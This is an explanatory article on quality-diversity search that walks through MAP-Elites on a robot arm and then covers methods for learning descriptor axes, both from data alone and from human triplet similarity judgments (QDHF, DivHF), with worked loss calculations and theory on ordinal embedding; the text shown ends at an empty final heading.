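# Learning diversity axes from human similarity judgments in quality-diversity search

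## What is quality-diversity search, and why does it need axes of difference?

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return a large collection of good solutions of different kinds, whereas ordinary optimisation returns a single best one. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps those that do well. A *solution* is one candidate the search produces, such as a set of joint angles for a robot, the controller of a walking machine or an image. Each solution has a *quality score*, which the search tries to raise and many papers call the objective or fitness. It also has a *descriptor*, a short list of numbers that describes what kind of solution it is, such as a robot's position after walking for three seconds. Papers also call the descriptor a measure, a diversity metric or a behaviour descriptor.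 Each number in the descriptor is a value along one *axis*, and the axes together span the *descriptor space*.

Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, give several reasons for wanting a collection of solutions. A robot controller that works in simulation may fail on the real machine, and a collection holds replacements. A walking robot also needs both slow and fast gaits to manoeuvre. If the quality score is speed, nothing makes an ordinary optimiser keep a slow gait, so variety has to come from a rule other than the score. The methods have spread beyond robotics. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French computing laboratory LORIA, lists recent uses that include Meta's search for adversarial prompts for its Llama 3 language model and Google's AlphaEvolve, a system for mathematical discovery.

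### MAP-Elites on a robot arm

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which Mouret and Clune (2015) first described in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It divides the descriptor space into *cells* and keeps at most one solution in each, the best found so far. The cells and their solutions make up the *archive*.

A common test case is a robot arm that moves in a flat plane; *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (2023) counts it among the most used in the field. A solution is a list of joint angles. The descriptor is the position (x, y) of the arm's tip. The quality score rewards arms that share the bending evenly among their joints, and it equals minus the variance of the angles. Many researchers add 1 to keep the totals positive, as in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization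 in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026), so that an arm with n joints scores

f(θ) = 1 − (1/n) Σ (θⱼ − θ̄)²

where θ̄ is the mean angle. An arm with all its joints at the same angle scores 1. MAP-Elites then runs as follows.

1. Generate some arms at random, compute each one's tip position and score, and put each in the cell where its tip falls. If two fall in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
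2. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its arm and change the copy's angles slightly.
3. Compute the new arm's tip position and score.
4. If its cell is empty, the new arm moves in. If the cell has an occupant with a lower score, the new arm replaces it and the algorithm throws the old one away. Otherwise the new arm goes.
5. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

Cully and Demiris ran this on an eight-joint arm with a grid of 100 by 100 cells, for 50,000 rounds of 200 arms each. A version with three joints, links of length 1 and four cells is small enough to work through by hand. The cells are the four quarters of the plane around the arm's base, and each angle is in radians, measured from the direction of the previous link (the first from the horizontal). In this example, the random start yields arms A, B and C, and small changes to A, each an improvement on the last, eventually yield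 D.

| Arm | Joint angles | Tip position | Cell | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, −0.3, −0.3 | (2.40, 1.64) | upper right | 0.68 |
| B | 1.5, 0.6, 0.3 | (−1.17, 2.54) | upper left | 0.74 |
| C | −0.6, 0, −0.3 | (2.27, −1.91) | lower right | 0.94 |
| D | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | (2.40, 1.64) | upper right | 1.00 |

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) gives the usual definitions of two numbers that summarise an archive. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a solution, and the *QD score* is the sum of all the solutions' quality scores. With A, B and C in place, three of the four cells are full, so coverage is 75 per cent, and the QD score is 0.68 + 0.74 + 0.94 = 2.36. When D replaces A, coverage stays at 75 per cent and the QD score rises to 2.68. Adding an arm that scores only 0.50 to the empty lower-left cell would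 then raise coverage to 100 per cent and the QD score to 3.18.

The QD score combines how many cells are filled with how good the solutions in them are. Four arms scoring 0.67 each would also add up to 2.68, which is one reason papers usually report coverage beside the QD score. The individual scores must also not be negative, since otherwise filling an empty cell could lower the total. On a square grid, even a perfect search reaches only about 79 per cent coverage, because the tip of an arm can reach only a disc, which takes up about that much of the square around it. Mouret and Clune avoided this problem by counting only the cells that some solution could fill, but many later papers divide by every cell in the grid.

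Most of the work in MAP-Elites happens in steps 2 to 4. When Cully and Demiris generated arms purely at random, the collection covered the space decently, but the arms were poor. Changing existing occupants works better partly because a solution for one cell can be a stepping stone to a solution for another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of solutions in a preliminary experiment on small neural networks and found lineages that passed through many regions of the archive before reaching a good solution.

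### How the descriptor decides what survives

Arms A and D put their tips on exactly the same point. A starts steeply and flattens out, so it arches over the straight line from base to tip. D starts low and curves upward, so it hangs below that line. Someone who needed the arm to reach over an obstacle would want A, but the search discarded it. The descriptor recorded only the tip position, so both arms landed in one cell, and the search kept D because it was more evenly bent. If the descriptor had recorded the height of the first elbow, which is 0.78 for A and 0.30 for D, a grid with a boundary between those values would have kept both.

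In practice, the choice of descriptor determines which differences a search looks for. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, point out that when the descriptor is the final position of a pushed object, the search looks for different end points but not for different paths to them. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025), in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, reverse the usual problem for a seven-joint arm by fixing the target in advance and searching for as many different joint configurations as possible that reach it.

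The descriptor determines what kind of variety the archive holds. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) compares two setups of MAP-Elites that researchers have run on the same six-legged robot. When the descriptor is the share of time each leg touches the ground and the score is speed, the archive fills with different ways of walking fast, which helps a robot that has just broken a leg. When the descriptor is the robot's final position and the score rewards facing the right way, the archive fills with ways of reaching different places, which helps with navigation. The two setups also use different quality scores, so the descriptor does not account for the whole contrast between them.

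A person or an algorithm has to choose a few axes, because a grid with every axis that might matter would have too many cells. With 50 steps along each axis, a grid has 2,500 cells for two axes, 125,000 for three and more than 15 billion for six.

### Where the axes come from

An expert usually writes the descriptors. Mouret and Clune presented this as a strength of MAP-Elites, since a user interested in the height and weight of robots can ask for the fastest robot at every combination of the two. This is still the normal arrangement, and *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes the descriptors of MAP-Elites as set by expert users. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) instead has a language model write the descriptor. Its prompt explains quality-diversity search, states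 the task and lists the physical quantities that the simulator can measure, which the model is asked to use in the descriptor. This saves labour, but code must still be able to express the difference that matters.

Often nobody can write down the axes along which solutions differ. There is no agreed formula for how one picture of a bear in a national park differs from another, which is why Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose image generation as a test in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, cite the video games StarCraft and Dota, where even experts struggle to quantify how two styles of play differ. Gaits are an intermediate case. Researchers commonly describe them by which feet touch the ground and when, which separates walking from hopping well enough. But Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, object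 that such descriptors take more expertise to write as tasks grow harder and limit the search to differences that somebody thought of beforehand.

A program can also learn the axes from the data alone. The best-known method is AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities), by Grillotti and Cully. Each robot controller produces a lot of sensor data when it runs, such as camera images or the full path of an object. AURORA compresses these data to a few numbers, which serve as the descriptor. The compressor can be principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, or an autoencoder, a neural network that passes its input through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct the input from that layer's output. AURORA repeatedly searches for a while with the current descriptor, then retrains the compressor on everything in the archive and recomputes every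 solution's descriptor. It retrains less often as the archive settles, for example at rounds 10, 30, 60 and 100. AURORA does not use a grid because the learned space has no fixed borders. It adds a new solution to the archive if the solution is further than a set distance from its nearest neighbour. Otherwise, the solution has to compete for a place.

This removes the expert, and in its designers' own tests AURORA performed about as well as search with hand-written descriptors. But a compressor keeps whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what people care about. Suppose the data on each gait of a walking robot were two unrelated numbers. The distance covered has a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the height to which the feet rise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The variances are 4 and 0.0025 square metres, so a single axis for distance retains 99.9 per cent of the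 total. Foot height disappears, although a person watching might find the difference between shuffling and prancing the most obvious one. Putting both numbers on the same scale would fix this example, but it would mean deciding that foot height matters as much as distance, and that decision cannot come from the data. In camera images, a compressor may keep a shifting background rather than a small gripper because the background covers more pixels.

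Grillotti and Cully acknowledged in 2022 that AURORA's range includes irrelevant behaviours as well as relevant ones, while an archive has limited room. They recorded which solutions proved useful for a given task and stretched the descriptor space around them so that more solutions would fit there. This works if there is a task to define usefulness. Ding et al. and Wang et al. go further and argue that axes learned from data alone tend to miss the differences people want, though both groups were proposing their own replacements.

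Two methods from 2025 are current examples of the data-only approach. The first, AutoQD, by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, starts from a record of how often a controller visits each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting for less. Under standard assumptions, this record completely identifies the controller. AutoQD turns each record into a long vector so that distances between vectors approximate a standard statistical distance between the records. It then reduces the vectors to a few axes with a form of principal component analysis that gives high-scoring controllers more weight. Like AURORA, it recomputes the axes as the archive grows.

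When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis re-sorted the solutions into archives built on hand-written descriptors, AutoQD had a higher average QD score on all six simulated robots than a search that had used those descriptors from the start. But on a two-legged walker, the learned axes seemed to give too much weight to the foot joints, and the search missed gaits that lift the whole leg. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it collected many ways of sliding slowly forward with slight joint movements. These differed by the statistical measure, but most were of little use for running.

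Vector Quantized-Elites, by Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, learns the cells as well as the axes. Its autoencoder assigns each compressed description to the nearest learned reference point. Each reference point serves as a cell, so solutions assigned to the same point compete. The cells therefore cluster where behaviour actually occurs. MAP-Elites with a hand-made grid had a higher QD score in an open arena, but Vector Quantized-Elites did better in an L-shaped space, where a hand-made grid includes places the robot cannot go. Learning which behaviours are possible helps the search, but it doesn't identify which differences a person would notice.

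The remaining source of axes is people. Wang and colleagues observe that someone who cannot define the difference between two styles of play can often still say which two of three examples are most alike. This answer is called a *triplet judgment*. The main methods that learn from triplet judgments are Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), from Ding and colleagues, and Diversity from Human Feedback (DivHF), from Wang and colleagues. These methods adapt reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer.

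A search can *game* any learned measure, which means scoring well on it in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an image search would game its descriptor if it filled many cells with pictures that are far apart on the learned axes but look the same to everyone.

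## How are people's similarity judgments turned into axes?

QDHF and DivHF each fit a function that takes a solution and returns a short list of numbers. MAP-Elites then uses that list as the descriptor, just as it would use one written by an expert. The two methods differ in the questions people are asked, the kind of function fitted and the formula used to measure the fit.

DivHF appeared on 10 October 2023 and QDHF on 18 October 2023, and Wang and colleagues treat QDHF as concurrent work. Earlier, in *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had shown people three movements of a robot arm and asked which two were most alike. They aimed to teach robots what people care about and did not use the answers to search for variety.

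### How QDHF builds a descriptor

Ding and colleagues build the descriptor in two stages. A *feature extractor*, f, turns a solution x into a list of numbers, y = f(x), and the judgments never change it. A *projection* then shortens y to a list z, with one number for each axis of the archive. They write this as z = Dr(y, θ), where θ stands for the projection's adjustable weights, which the judgments determine. Their projection is linear, so each number in z is a weighted sum of the features:

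z₁ = w₁₁y₁ + w₁₂y₂ + …

z₂ = w₂₁y₁ + w₂₂y₂ + …

They used two axes in each of their three tasks.

| Task | Features | Judgments | Who answers | Archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm with ten joints | 20 numbers: the cosine and sine of each link's direction | 1,000 | simulated judge | 50 × 50 cells |
| Robot in a maze | the robot's x and y position at every step | 200 | simulated judge | 50 × 50 cells |
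| Images for a text prompt | 512 numbers from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions | 10,000 | stand-in judge | 20 × 20 cells |

A *simulated judge* is a program that answers similarity questions using a known, hand-written descriptor, which in these tasks is the position of the arm's tip or the robot's final position. A *stand-in judge* is a model that has learned from human similarity judgments and answers new questions in people's place. For the images, this model was DreamSim. No person answered questions during any of these searches, so the only human judgments involved were those in DreamSim's training data.

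How well a projection can match people's judgments depends on the features it starts from. The horizontal position of an arm's tip is the sum of the cosines of its links' directions, multiplied by the length of a link, and the vertical position is the same with sines. Both are weighted sums of the 20 features, so a perfect projection exists for a judge who cares about the tip, and training only has to find it. The maze task is similar, since the robot's final position is the last pair of numbers in its list of features. A linear projection would work less well for a judge who cared about the highest point anywhere on the arm, because a maximum is not a weighted sum. A non-linear projection would help in that case, and Ding and colleagues note that their framework could use one. But no projection can restore a difference that the features leave out. If CLIP gave two pictures the same 512 numbers,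 they would land in the same cell whatever people said about them.

Two axes are very few for a model of similarity, and DreamSim itself compares images by lists of 512 numbers. An archive needs few axes to keep the number of cells manageable, but Ding and colleagues argue that the squeeze is also good for learning. They appeal to the *information bottleneck*, a principle on which the best summary Z of some data X is the one that minimises

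I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Y is the thing to predict and β sets how much prediction counts. In QDHF, X is the solution, Z its descriptor and Y the judge's answer. With only two numbers available, the projection has little room for anything that does not help to predict answers. This is an interpretation of the method, since QDHF never computes either quantity. It also assumes that two axes are enough. A judge who pays attention to five unrelated differences cannot have all of them in a two-number descriptor.

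### What the judge is asked

In QDHF, a judge sees three solutions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and says whether x₂ or x₃ is more like x₁. The judge must pick one but doesn't have to give a reason.

A similarity judgment can depend entirely on what the judge notices. In the small MAP-Elites example, arm A arches over to the same point that arm D reaches from below, while arm B reaches up and back to the other side. Asked whether A is more like B or D, a judge who looks at the tip will choose D, but one who looks at the height of the first elbow will choose B, because the heights are 0.78 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.30 for D. The features can represent either judgment, since they include the sine of the first link's direction, which is the elbow's height. The judge's answer moves the weights towards the matching projection.

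### From an answer to a change in the axes

QDHF turns each answer into a number, the *triplet loss*, that is large when the current projection disagrees with the judge. If the judge has said that x₁ is more like x₂ than like x₃, the loss is

max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two points in the descriptor space and m is a small positive number called the *margin*. Ding and colleagues leave both general. Suppose D is ordinary straight-line distance, the margin is 0.05 and the current projection gives

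z₁ = (0, 0), z₂ = (0.6, 0.8), z₃ = (0.3, 0.4).

Then z₂ is 1.0 away from z₁ and z₃ is only 0.5 away, although the judge said x₂ was closer. The loss is 0.05 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.55. Training lowers it by pulling z₂ towards z₁ and pushing z₃ away. If each point moves by 0.1, the distances become 0.9 and 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.35. The loss reaches zero once z₃ is further from z₁ than z₂ is by at least the margin of 0.05, for instance when z₂ is 0.70 away and z₃ is 0.75 away. The judge's answer then has no effect on training unless later updates shrink the gap below the margin again.

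The margin prevents a projection from reaching zero loss by putting every solution on the same point. Such a projection makes both distances zero, so without the margin its loss would be zero. With a margin of 0.05, its loss is 0.05 on every question.

Training changes only the weights, which apply to every solution, so it cannot move the points one by one. For example, a walking robot's gaits might be described by two features, the distance the robot covers and how high it lifts its feet. Gait 1 covers 3 metres and lifts the feet 0.05 metres. Gait 2 covers 5 metres and lifts them 0.06 metres. Gait 3 covers 3.5 metres and lifts them 0.20 metres. A judge says that gait 1 is more similar to gait 2 than to gait 3, since gaits 1 and 2 shuffle and gait 3 prances.

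Suppose the descriptor has one axis, which starts with a weight of 1 on distance covered and 0 on foot height. On this axis, gaits 1 and 2 are 2 apart and gaits 1 and 3 are 0.5 apart, so the loss is 0.05 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.55. Each training step lowers the weight on distance covered and raises the weight on foot height. With weights of 0.1 and 5, gaits 1 and 2 would be only 0.25 apart and gaits 1 and 3 would be 0.80 apart, so the loss would be zero. Every other gait would move as well. Two gaits that cover the same distance but differ in foot height were at the same point on the old axis and would now be apart. The judge's answer shows how much foot height matters compared with distance, which principal component analysis could not get from the data.

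The formula works the same way whether or not the similarity judgments come from people. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) introduces AURORA-XCon, a version of AURORA that uses the same kind of loss without any judge. The program takes one solution from the archive, draws two others at random, and treats the one whose quality score is closer to the first solution's as more similar. The resulting axes arrange solutions by how well they perform. QDHF's axes reflect human judgment only as far as the answers do, and answers chosen by another rule would produce different axes from the same solutions and loss.

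### Asking again as the search improves

QDHF collects judgments in four equal batches during the search, at iteration 1 and at 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the run, rather than all at the start. For the ten-joint arm, with 1,000 iterations and 1,000 judgments, it collects 250 judgments at each of iterations 1, 100, 250 and 500.

1. Generate random arms, ask the judge 250 questions about them and fit the projection to the answers.
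2. Run MAP-Elites on the resulting axes until iteration 100.
3. Draw arms from the archive, ask 250 new questions about them and refit the projection to the old and new answers together.
4. Compute a new descriptor for every arm in the archive, sort the arms into a fresh archive and carry on searching.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at iterations 250 and 500, then search on unchanged axes to the end.

Each iteration generates 100 arms, so the search tries 100,000 arms using 1,000 answers. Ding and colleagues explain that the updates become less frequent because the learned axes become more robust during the run.

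People need to be asked again because their early judgments become less useful as the search progresses. Random solutions are often poor, and the differences between them may not be the ones that matter among good solutions. For example, most random controllers make a walking robot fall over. Questions about them might train the projection to distinguish falling forwards from falling backwards, which doesn't help once the robots can walk. The loss makes this worse because each answer changes the weight on a feature only to the extent that the three solutions differ in that feature. If no early walker lifts its feet, the early answers leave the weight on foot height at its arbitrary initial value. When the search later discovers prancing gaits, their place in the archive depends partly on that value until somebody answers questions about them.

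Each time QDHF refits the projection, its total loss is an unweighted sum over old and new triplets. Ding and colleagues intend this to retain what the projection has already learned. The answers about random solutions therefore make up half of the data at the second fit, a third at the third and a quarter at the last. They continue to influence the projection through the last fit, which helps if they still apply but does harm otherwise.

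Ding and colleagues also define a simpler method, *QDHF-Base*, which asks every question about random solutions, fits the projection once and then searches on fixed axes. This is the usual order in reinforcement learning from human feedback. QDHF and QDHF-Base receive the same number of answers in the experiments, so comparing them tests whether spreading the questions over the run improves the results. On the arm task it did, by a wide margin. But QDHF needs someone available at four points during the search, while QDHF-Base needs judges only once, before it begins. A model can stand in for the human judges, but then the axes depend on how well it predicts their answers.

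Re-sorting the archive can also lose solutions. Two arms in separate cells under the old axes may share a cell under the new ones, and only the better one stays. Re-sorting also does not restore arms that the search discarded earlier. If the first projection happened to resemble the position of the tip, arm D would displace arm A, as it did in the small example. If later answers showed that the judge cared about arches, the new axes would put A and D in separate cells, but the search would have to find A again.

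The learned axes also affect the questions put to the judge. From the second batch onwards, the judge sees only solutions that survived under earlier axes. Those solutions still differ in ways that the axes ignore, but the search does nothing to preserve these differences, so some may be rare or missing by the time the judge could point them out. The first batch consists of random solutions, which are poor in quality but which no learned axis has filtered.

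### What DivHF does differently

Wang and colleagues also show the judge three solutions, but ask which pair is most similar and which is most different. These two choices rank all three pairs, since the remaining pair must come between them. The question has six possible answers, compared with two in QDHF and three in the question Bobu and colleagues used, where the judge picks only the most similar pair.

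One DivHF answer gives as much information as three QDHF answers about the same solutions. If solutions 1 and 2 are the most similar pair and 1 and 3 the most different, then 1 is more like 2 than 3, 2 is more like 1 than 3, and 3 is more like 2 than 1. Three separate QDHF answers could also contradict one another. A judge might say that 1 is closer to 2 than to 3, that 2 is closer to 3 than to 1, and that 3 is closer to 1 than to 2, and no arrangement of points satisfies all three. DivHF's question rules out such contradictions, which makes the data cleaner, although a contradiction can be a useful sign that the judge finds the solutions hard to compare. The DivHF question also takes more work to answer, because the judge has to compare three pairs.

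DivHF fits a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network that is more flexible than a linear projection. The LSTM processes a robot's whole *trajectory*, the record of its states from start to finish, one moment at a time. It carries a summary forward at each step and outputs the descriptor at the end. It can in principle detect differences in timing, such as whether two legs swing together or take turns, without anyone designing a feature for them. In QDHF, the feature extractor would have to represent that timing before a linear projection could use it.

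This flexibility requires more judgments. Wang and colleagues used 25,000 answers, all from a simulated judge, to train DivHF's descriptors for simulated running and walking robots, and they list the number of questions among the method's limitations. At ten seconds an answer, a person would need about 69 hours to answer that many, compared with less than three hours for the 1,000 questions that QDHF used for the arm. The tasks differ, so this does not show that DivHF needs 25 times as many answers for the same task. But a network that learns its own features from raw trajectories has many more weights to fit than the arm's projection, which has only 40.

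In their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the descriptor before giving it to MAP-Elites. QDHF-Base uses the same order, so the concern about stale judgments also applies here if the training trajectories look unlike those the search later finds. Neither DivHF's question nor its loss requires this order, so the question could be combined with QDHF's schedule.

### DivHF's loss

DivHF computes a similarity score for each pair of solutions from their descriptors and turns the scores into a probability. Let s₁ be the similarity of the pair that the judge called more alike and s₂ the similarity of another pair in the same three. The model's probability for the judge's answer is

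P = exp(s₁/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T))

where T, the *temperature*, sets how sharply the probability responds to a difference in similarity. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The loss is the *cross-entropy*, which for a single definite answer is −ln P. It is small when the model gave the judge's answer a high probability and large when it gave a low one.

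Suppose the descriptors give a similarity of 0.2 to the pair that the judge called alike and 0.8 to the other pair, with a temperature T of 1. Then P = 1.221 / (1.221 + 2.226) = 0.354, and the loss is 1.04. The similarities are in the wrong order, so training raises the first and lowers the second. A lower temperature makes the loss for the same mistake much larger. At T = 0.1, P is about 0.002 and the loss is 6.0.

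Once the order is right, QDHF's triplet loss drops to zero at the margin, and that answer no longer affects training. The Bradley-Terry loss only approaches zero, so training continues to separate the pairs, though more weakly. If training reversed the similarities in the example, to 0.8 for the pair judged alike and 0.2 for the other, P would be 0.646 and the loss 0.44.

The two losses also behave differently when judges disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of people say that x₁ is more like x₂ and 30 per cent say x₃, and suppose training can place these three points freely. The average triplet loss is lowest when x₃ is further from x₁ than x₂ is by exactly the margin. The same would be true if 95 per cent chose x₂, so the triplet loss records only which answer had the majority. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when P equals the share of people who chose x₂. At a temperature of 1, this requires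 a difference in similarity of 0.85 for a 70 per cent majority and 2.94 for a 95 per cent majority. DivHF's loss can therefore record how strongly people agree, provided that several of them answer the same or similar questions.

Wang and colleagues found that DivHF predicted their simulated judge's answers better than QDHF did, and concluded that optimising a proportion is better than optimising a difference. This explanation is not quite convincing, because although P is a proportion, it depends only on the difference between the two similarities. Adding 0.1 to both in the example would leave P at 0.354. If the loss made DivHF better, the more likely cause is its smooth curve, which lets DivHF keep learning from answers that no longer contribute to the triplet loss, or the way the similarity score depends on the descriptors.

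### Different is not the same as better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses comparisons, and often the same Bradley-Terry formula. Bobu and colleagues set out the two side by side. To learn what someone prefers, they show two robot movements, A and B, and ask which is better. The probability that the person chooses A is

P = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is a *reward*, a single number for how good a movement is. The reward belongs to one movement at a time. A similarity, by contrast, belongs to a pair, and it does not rank the members of that pair.

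Triplet judgments capture how solutions differ but not how good they are. A judge may rightly call two robot controllers alike if both make the robot fall over immediately, or if both make it walk beautifully. Preference ratings don't show how similar things are, since someone may give equal ratings to two pictures that are near-copies or to two that have nothing in common.

Similarity judgments divide the archive into kinds of solutions, but QDHF still needs a separate quality score to choose which solution represents each kind. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, the arm was scored on how evenly it bent, the maze robot on the reward it accumulated, and the image on how well it matched the prompt, as measured by CLIP. A person who never looks at the quality score can improve the axes without noticing that every cell holds a poor solution.

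Bobu and colleagues saw the separation as an advantage. Their example is a household robot carrying a mug of coffee. Its owner sometimes wants the mug close to the table in case it slips, and sometimes well above it to keep clear of hot food. The preference changes, but height above the table matters in both cases. They therefore asked similarity questions first, to learn which features matter, and then preference questions, to learn what each person wanted. Their similarity loss is close to QDHF's. It uses squared distances. Because their question does not single out one movement as the reference, they apply the triplet loss twice, using each member of the pair the person judged most alike as the reference in turn.

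However, some people in the study by Bobu and colleagues reported that they struggled to trade off the different features, and the researchers concluded that similarity questions might not be entirely free of preference. With the gaits, for example, someone who has to say whether a slow shuffle is more like a fast shuffle or a slow prance must decide whether speed or foot height matters more, and the answer may well depend on what they want the robot to do.

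## What do similarity judgments determine, and what do they leave open?

Similarity judgments leave part of the descriptor space undetermined, even when the judge applies a single idea of difference and never makes a mistake. Working out which part is a problem in *ordinal embedding*, which places items as points so that the distances between them agree with comparisons such as "item 1 is closer to item 2 than to item 3". Psychologists have long studied this as *non-metric multidimensional scaling*, called "non-metric" because the data give only the order of the distances, not their sizes. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, credits the pioneering work to Shepard in 1962 and Kruskal in 1964.

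### Many spaces fit the same answers

Shifting all the points by the same amount leaves the order of their distances unchanged. So does turning the whole arrangement, reflecting it in a mirror or enlarging it. A combination of these changes is a *similarity transformation*:

f(x) = λR(x) + b

where λ is a positive number that sets the scale, R is a rotation or reflection and b is a shift. If one arrangement fits all of a judge's answers, every arrangement that a similarity transformation makes from it fits them too. Asking more questions cannot narrow the choice.

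For QDHF's linear projection, the ambiguity is visible in the algebra. Let W be the table of weights, so that a solution with features y has the descriptor Wy. The squared straight-line distance between two solutions is

(y₁ − y₂)ᵀ WᵀW (y₁ − y₂)

where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. Rotating the descriptor space replaces W by RW. But (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW, because RᵀR cancels out for any rotation. All the distances stay the same, so W and RW fit every judgment equally well. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, accordingly treat the matrix K = WᵀW, rather than W, as the thing to learn. The angle of rotation and the overall scale affect no comparison, so even a complete set of perfect answers would determine only 38 numbers for the ten-joint arm, whose projection has 40 weights. The margin in QDHF's loss does influence the scale, but the margin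 is a setting of the method and carries no information about the judge.

DivHF also leaves open how far a point lies from the origin. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues compared descriptors by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two points as seen from the origin. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) proves that, with enough items, comparisons of this kind determine directions up to a rotation or reflection. The points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) lie in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, as it would be for identical points, although MAP-Elites could put them in different cells. A two-legged robot's descriptor has two numbers, and DivHF's loss depends only on the angle they form. The network and its training determine the distance from the origin.

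### What a rotation does to an archive

The rotation matters because the usual MAP-Elites grid has its borders along the axes, so turning the space moves solutions across borders without changing the distances between solutions. With cells of width 1, the points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) share a cell, so the search keeps only the better solution. If training had produced the same space turned by 45°, they would still be 1.13 apart, but they would be at (0, 0.14) and (0, 1.27), in different cells, and both would survive. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (1.1, 0.1) are only 0.2 apart but in different cells. After the turn they are at (0.57, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.85), in the same cell.

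People's similarity judgments give a space, but the direction of each axis and the position of each border depend partly on accidents of training, such as the model's initial weights. Ding and colleagues' figures show QDHF's descriptor space for the maze task as a rotated version of the maze. Wang and colleagues report that rotating DivHF's learned space anticlockwise roughly recovers the simulated judge's space. Both groups present these results as signs of success, which is fair because the judgments could not have determined the rotation.

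In a fine grid, rotating the learned space has a mostly local effect on survival, because two solutions more than 1.41 cell widths apart can never share a square cell. Rotation affects coverage more. Suppose the possible solutions fill a square that a 50 × 50 grid fits exactly. If training learns the same square turned by 45°, a 50 × 50 grid must be 1.41 times as wide and as tall to contain it, which doubles the grid's area. The solutions can then reach only about 1,250 of the 2,500 cells. Two runs can therefore learn the same distances between solutions and still report very different coverage of their archives.

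The rotation also affects what the axes appear to mean. Ding and colleagues describe trends in a grid of pictures of a bear in a national park. From left to right, the bears get smaller and the scenery changes from land to water, although these trends are unrelated. The vertical axis runs from rocky to green. The same space turned by 45° would fit the judgments just as well and would mix all three trends on both axes. A user of such an archive has reason to trust that neighbouring pictures are alike, but much less reason to think an axis matches a concept people hold.

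Judgments determine how much a difference in one direction counts compared with a difference in another, because a similarity transformation scales all directions equally. AURORA, which uses no judgments, also learned a rotated maze, but Ding and colleagues found that QDHF captured the maze's scale more accurately, especially in areas the search had explored little. A grid fitted to the range of the solutions can undo this weighting. If solutions spread over 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in the other, 50 columns and 50 rows make cells of 0.2 by 0.02. The search then separates solutions in the second direction by differences that the judge considered ten times smaller than those in the first.

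### How closely the answers can pin down a space

At best, similarity judgments determine a space up to a similarity transformation, and only with many solutions. For example, suppose four solutions lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 12. All 12 triplet questions about them have the same answers if the last two solutions move to 100 and 102. Fifty cells fitted to the first arrangement put each solution in its own cell. When fitted to the second, each cell is about 2 wide and the four solutions occupy only two cells, so the answers do not determine which archive is right.

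More solutions reduce this freedom. If x is judged closer to y than to y′, it must lie on y's side of the boundary halfway between y and y′. As solutions fill the space, these boundaries divide it into smaller regions, leaving x almost no room to move without contradicting a judgment. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, cite earlier studies in which the remaining freedom in two dimensions was negligible with only 10 or 15 items.

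In *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) retell Shepard's 1966 argument for the limiting case, in which items fill the whole plane. Suppose some rearrangement of the items preserves every comparison. Points at equal distances from x must still be at equal distances from it afterwards, so the rearrangement turns circles into circles. Only similarity transformations and rearrangements involving an inversion do that. An inversion turns a circle inside out and swaps near and far, which would change the comparisons, so the rearrangement must be a similarity transformation.

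*Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved the conjectured result for finite sets: the order of all the distances determines a large set of points approximately, up to a similarity transformation. The theorem assumes that the points become dense in a suitable region, such as a finite union of balls, as their number grows. It also uses comparisons between pairs with no item in common, which triplet judgments do not provide. Arias-Castro extended the result to triplets in 2015 and later, with colleagues, removed the requirement that the region be open and connected.

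These proofs assume that straight-line distance in a space with a known number of dimensions explains every answer, and that all the answers are available. Whether people's sense of similarity behaves like a distance at all is a separate, psychological question.

### How many answers it takes

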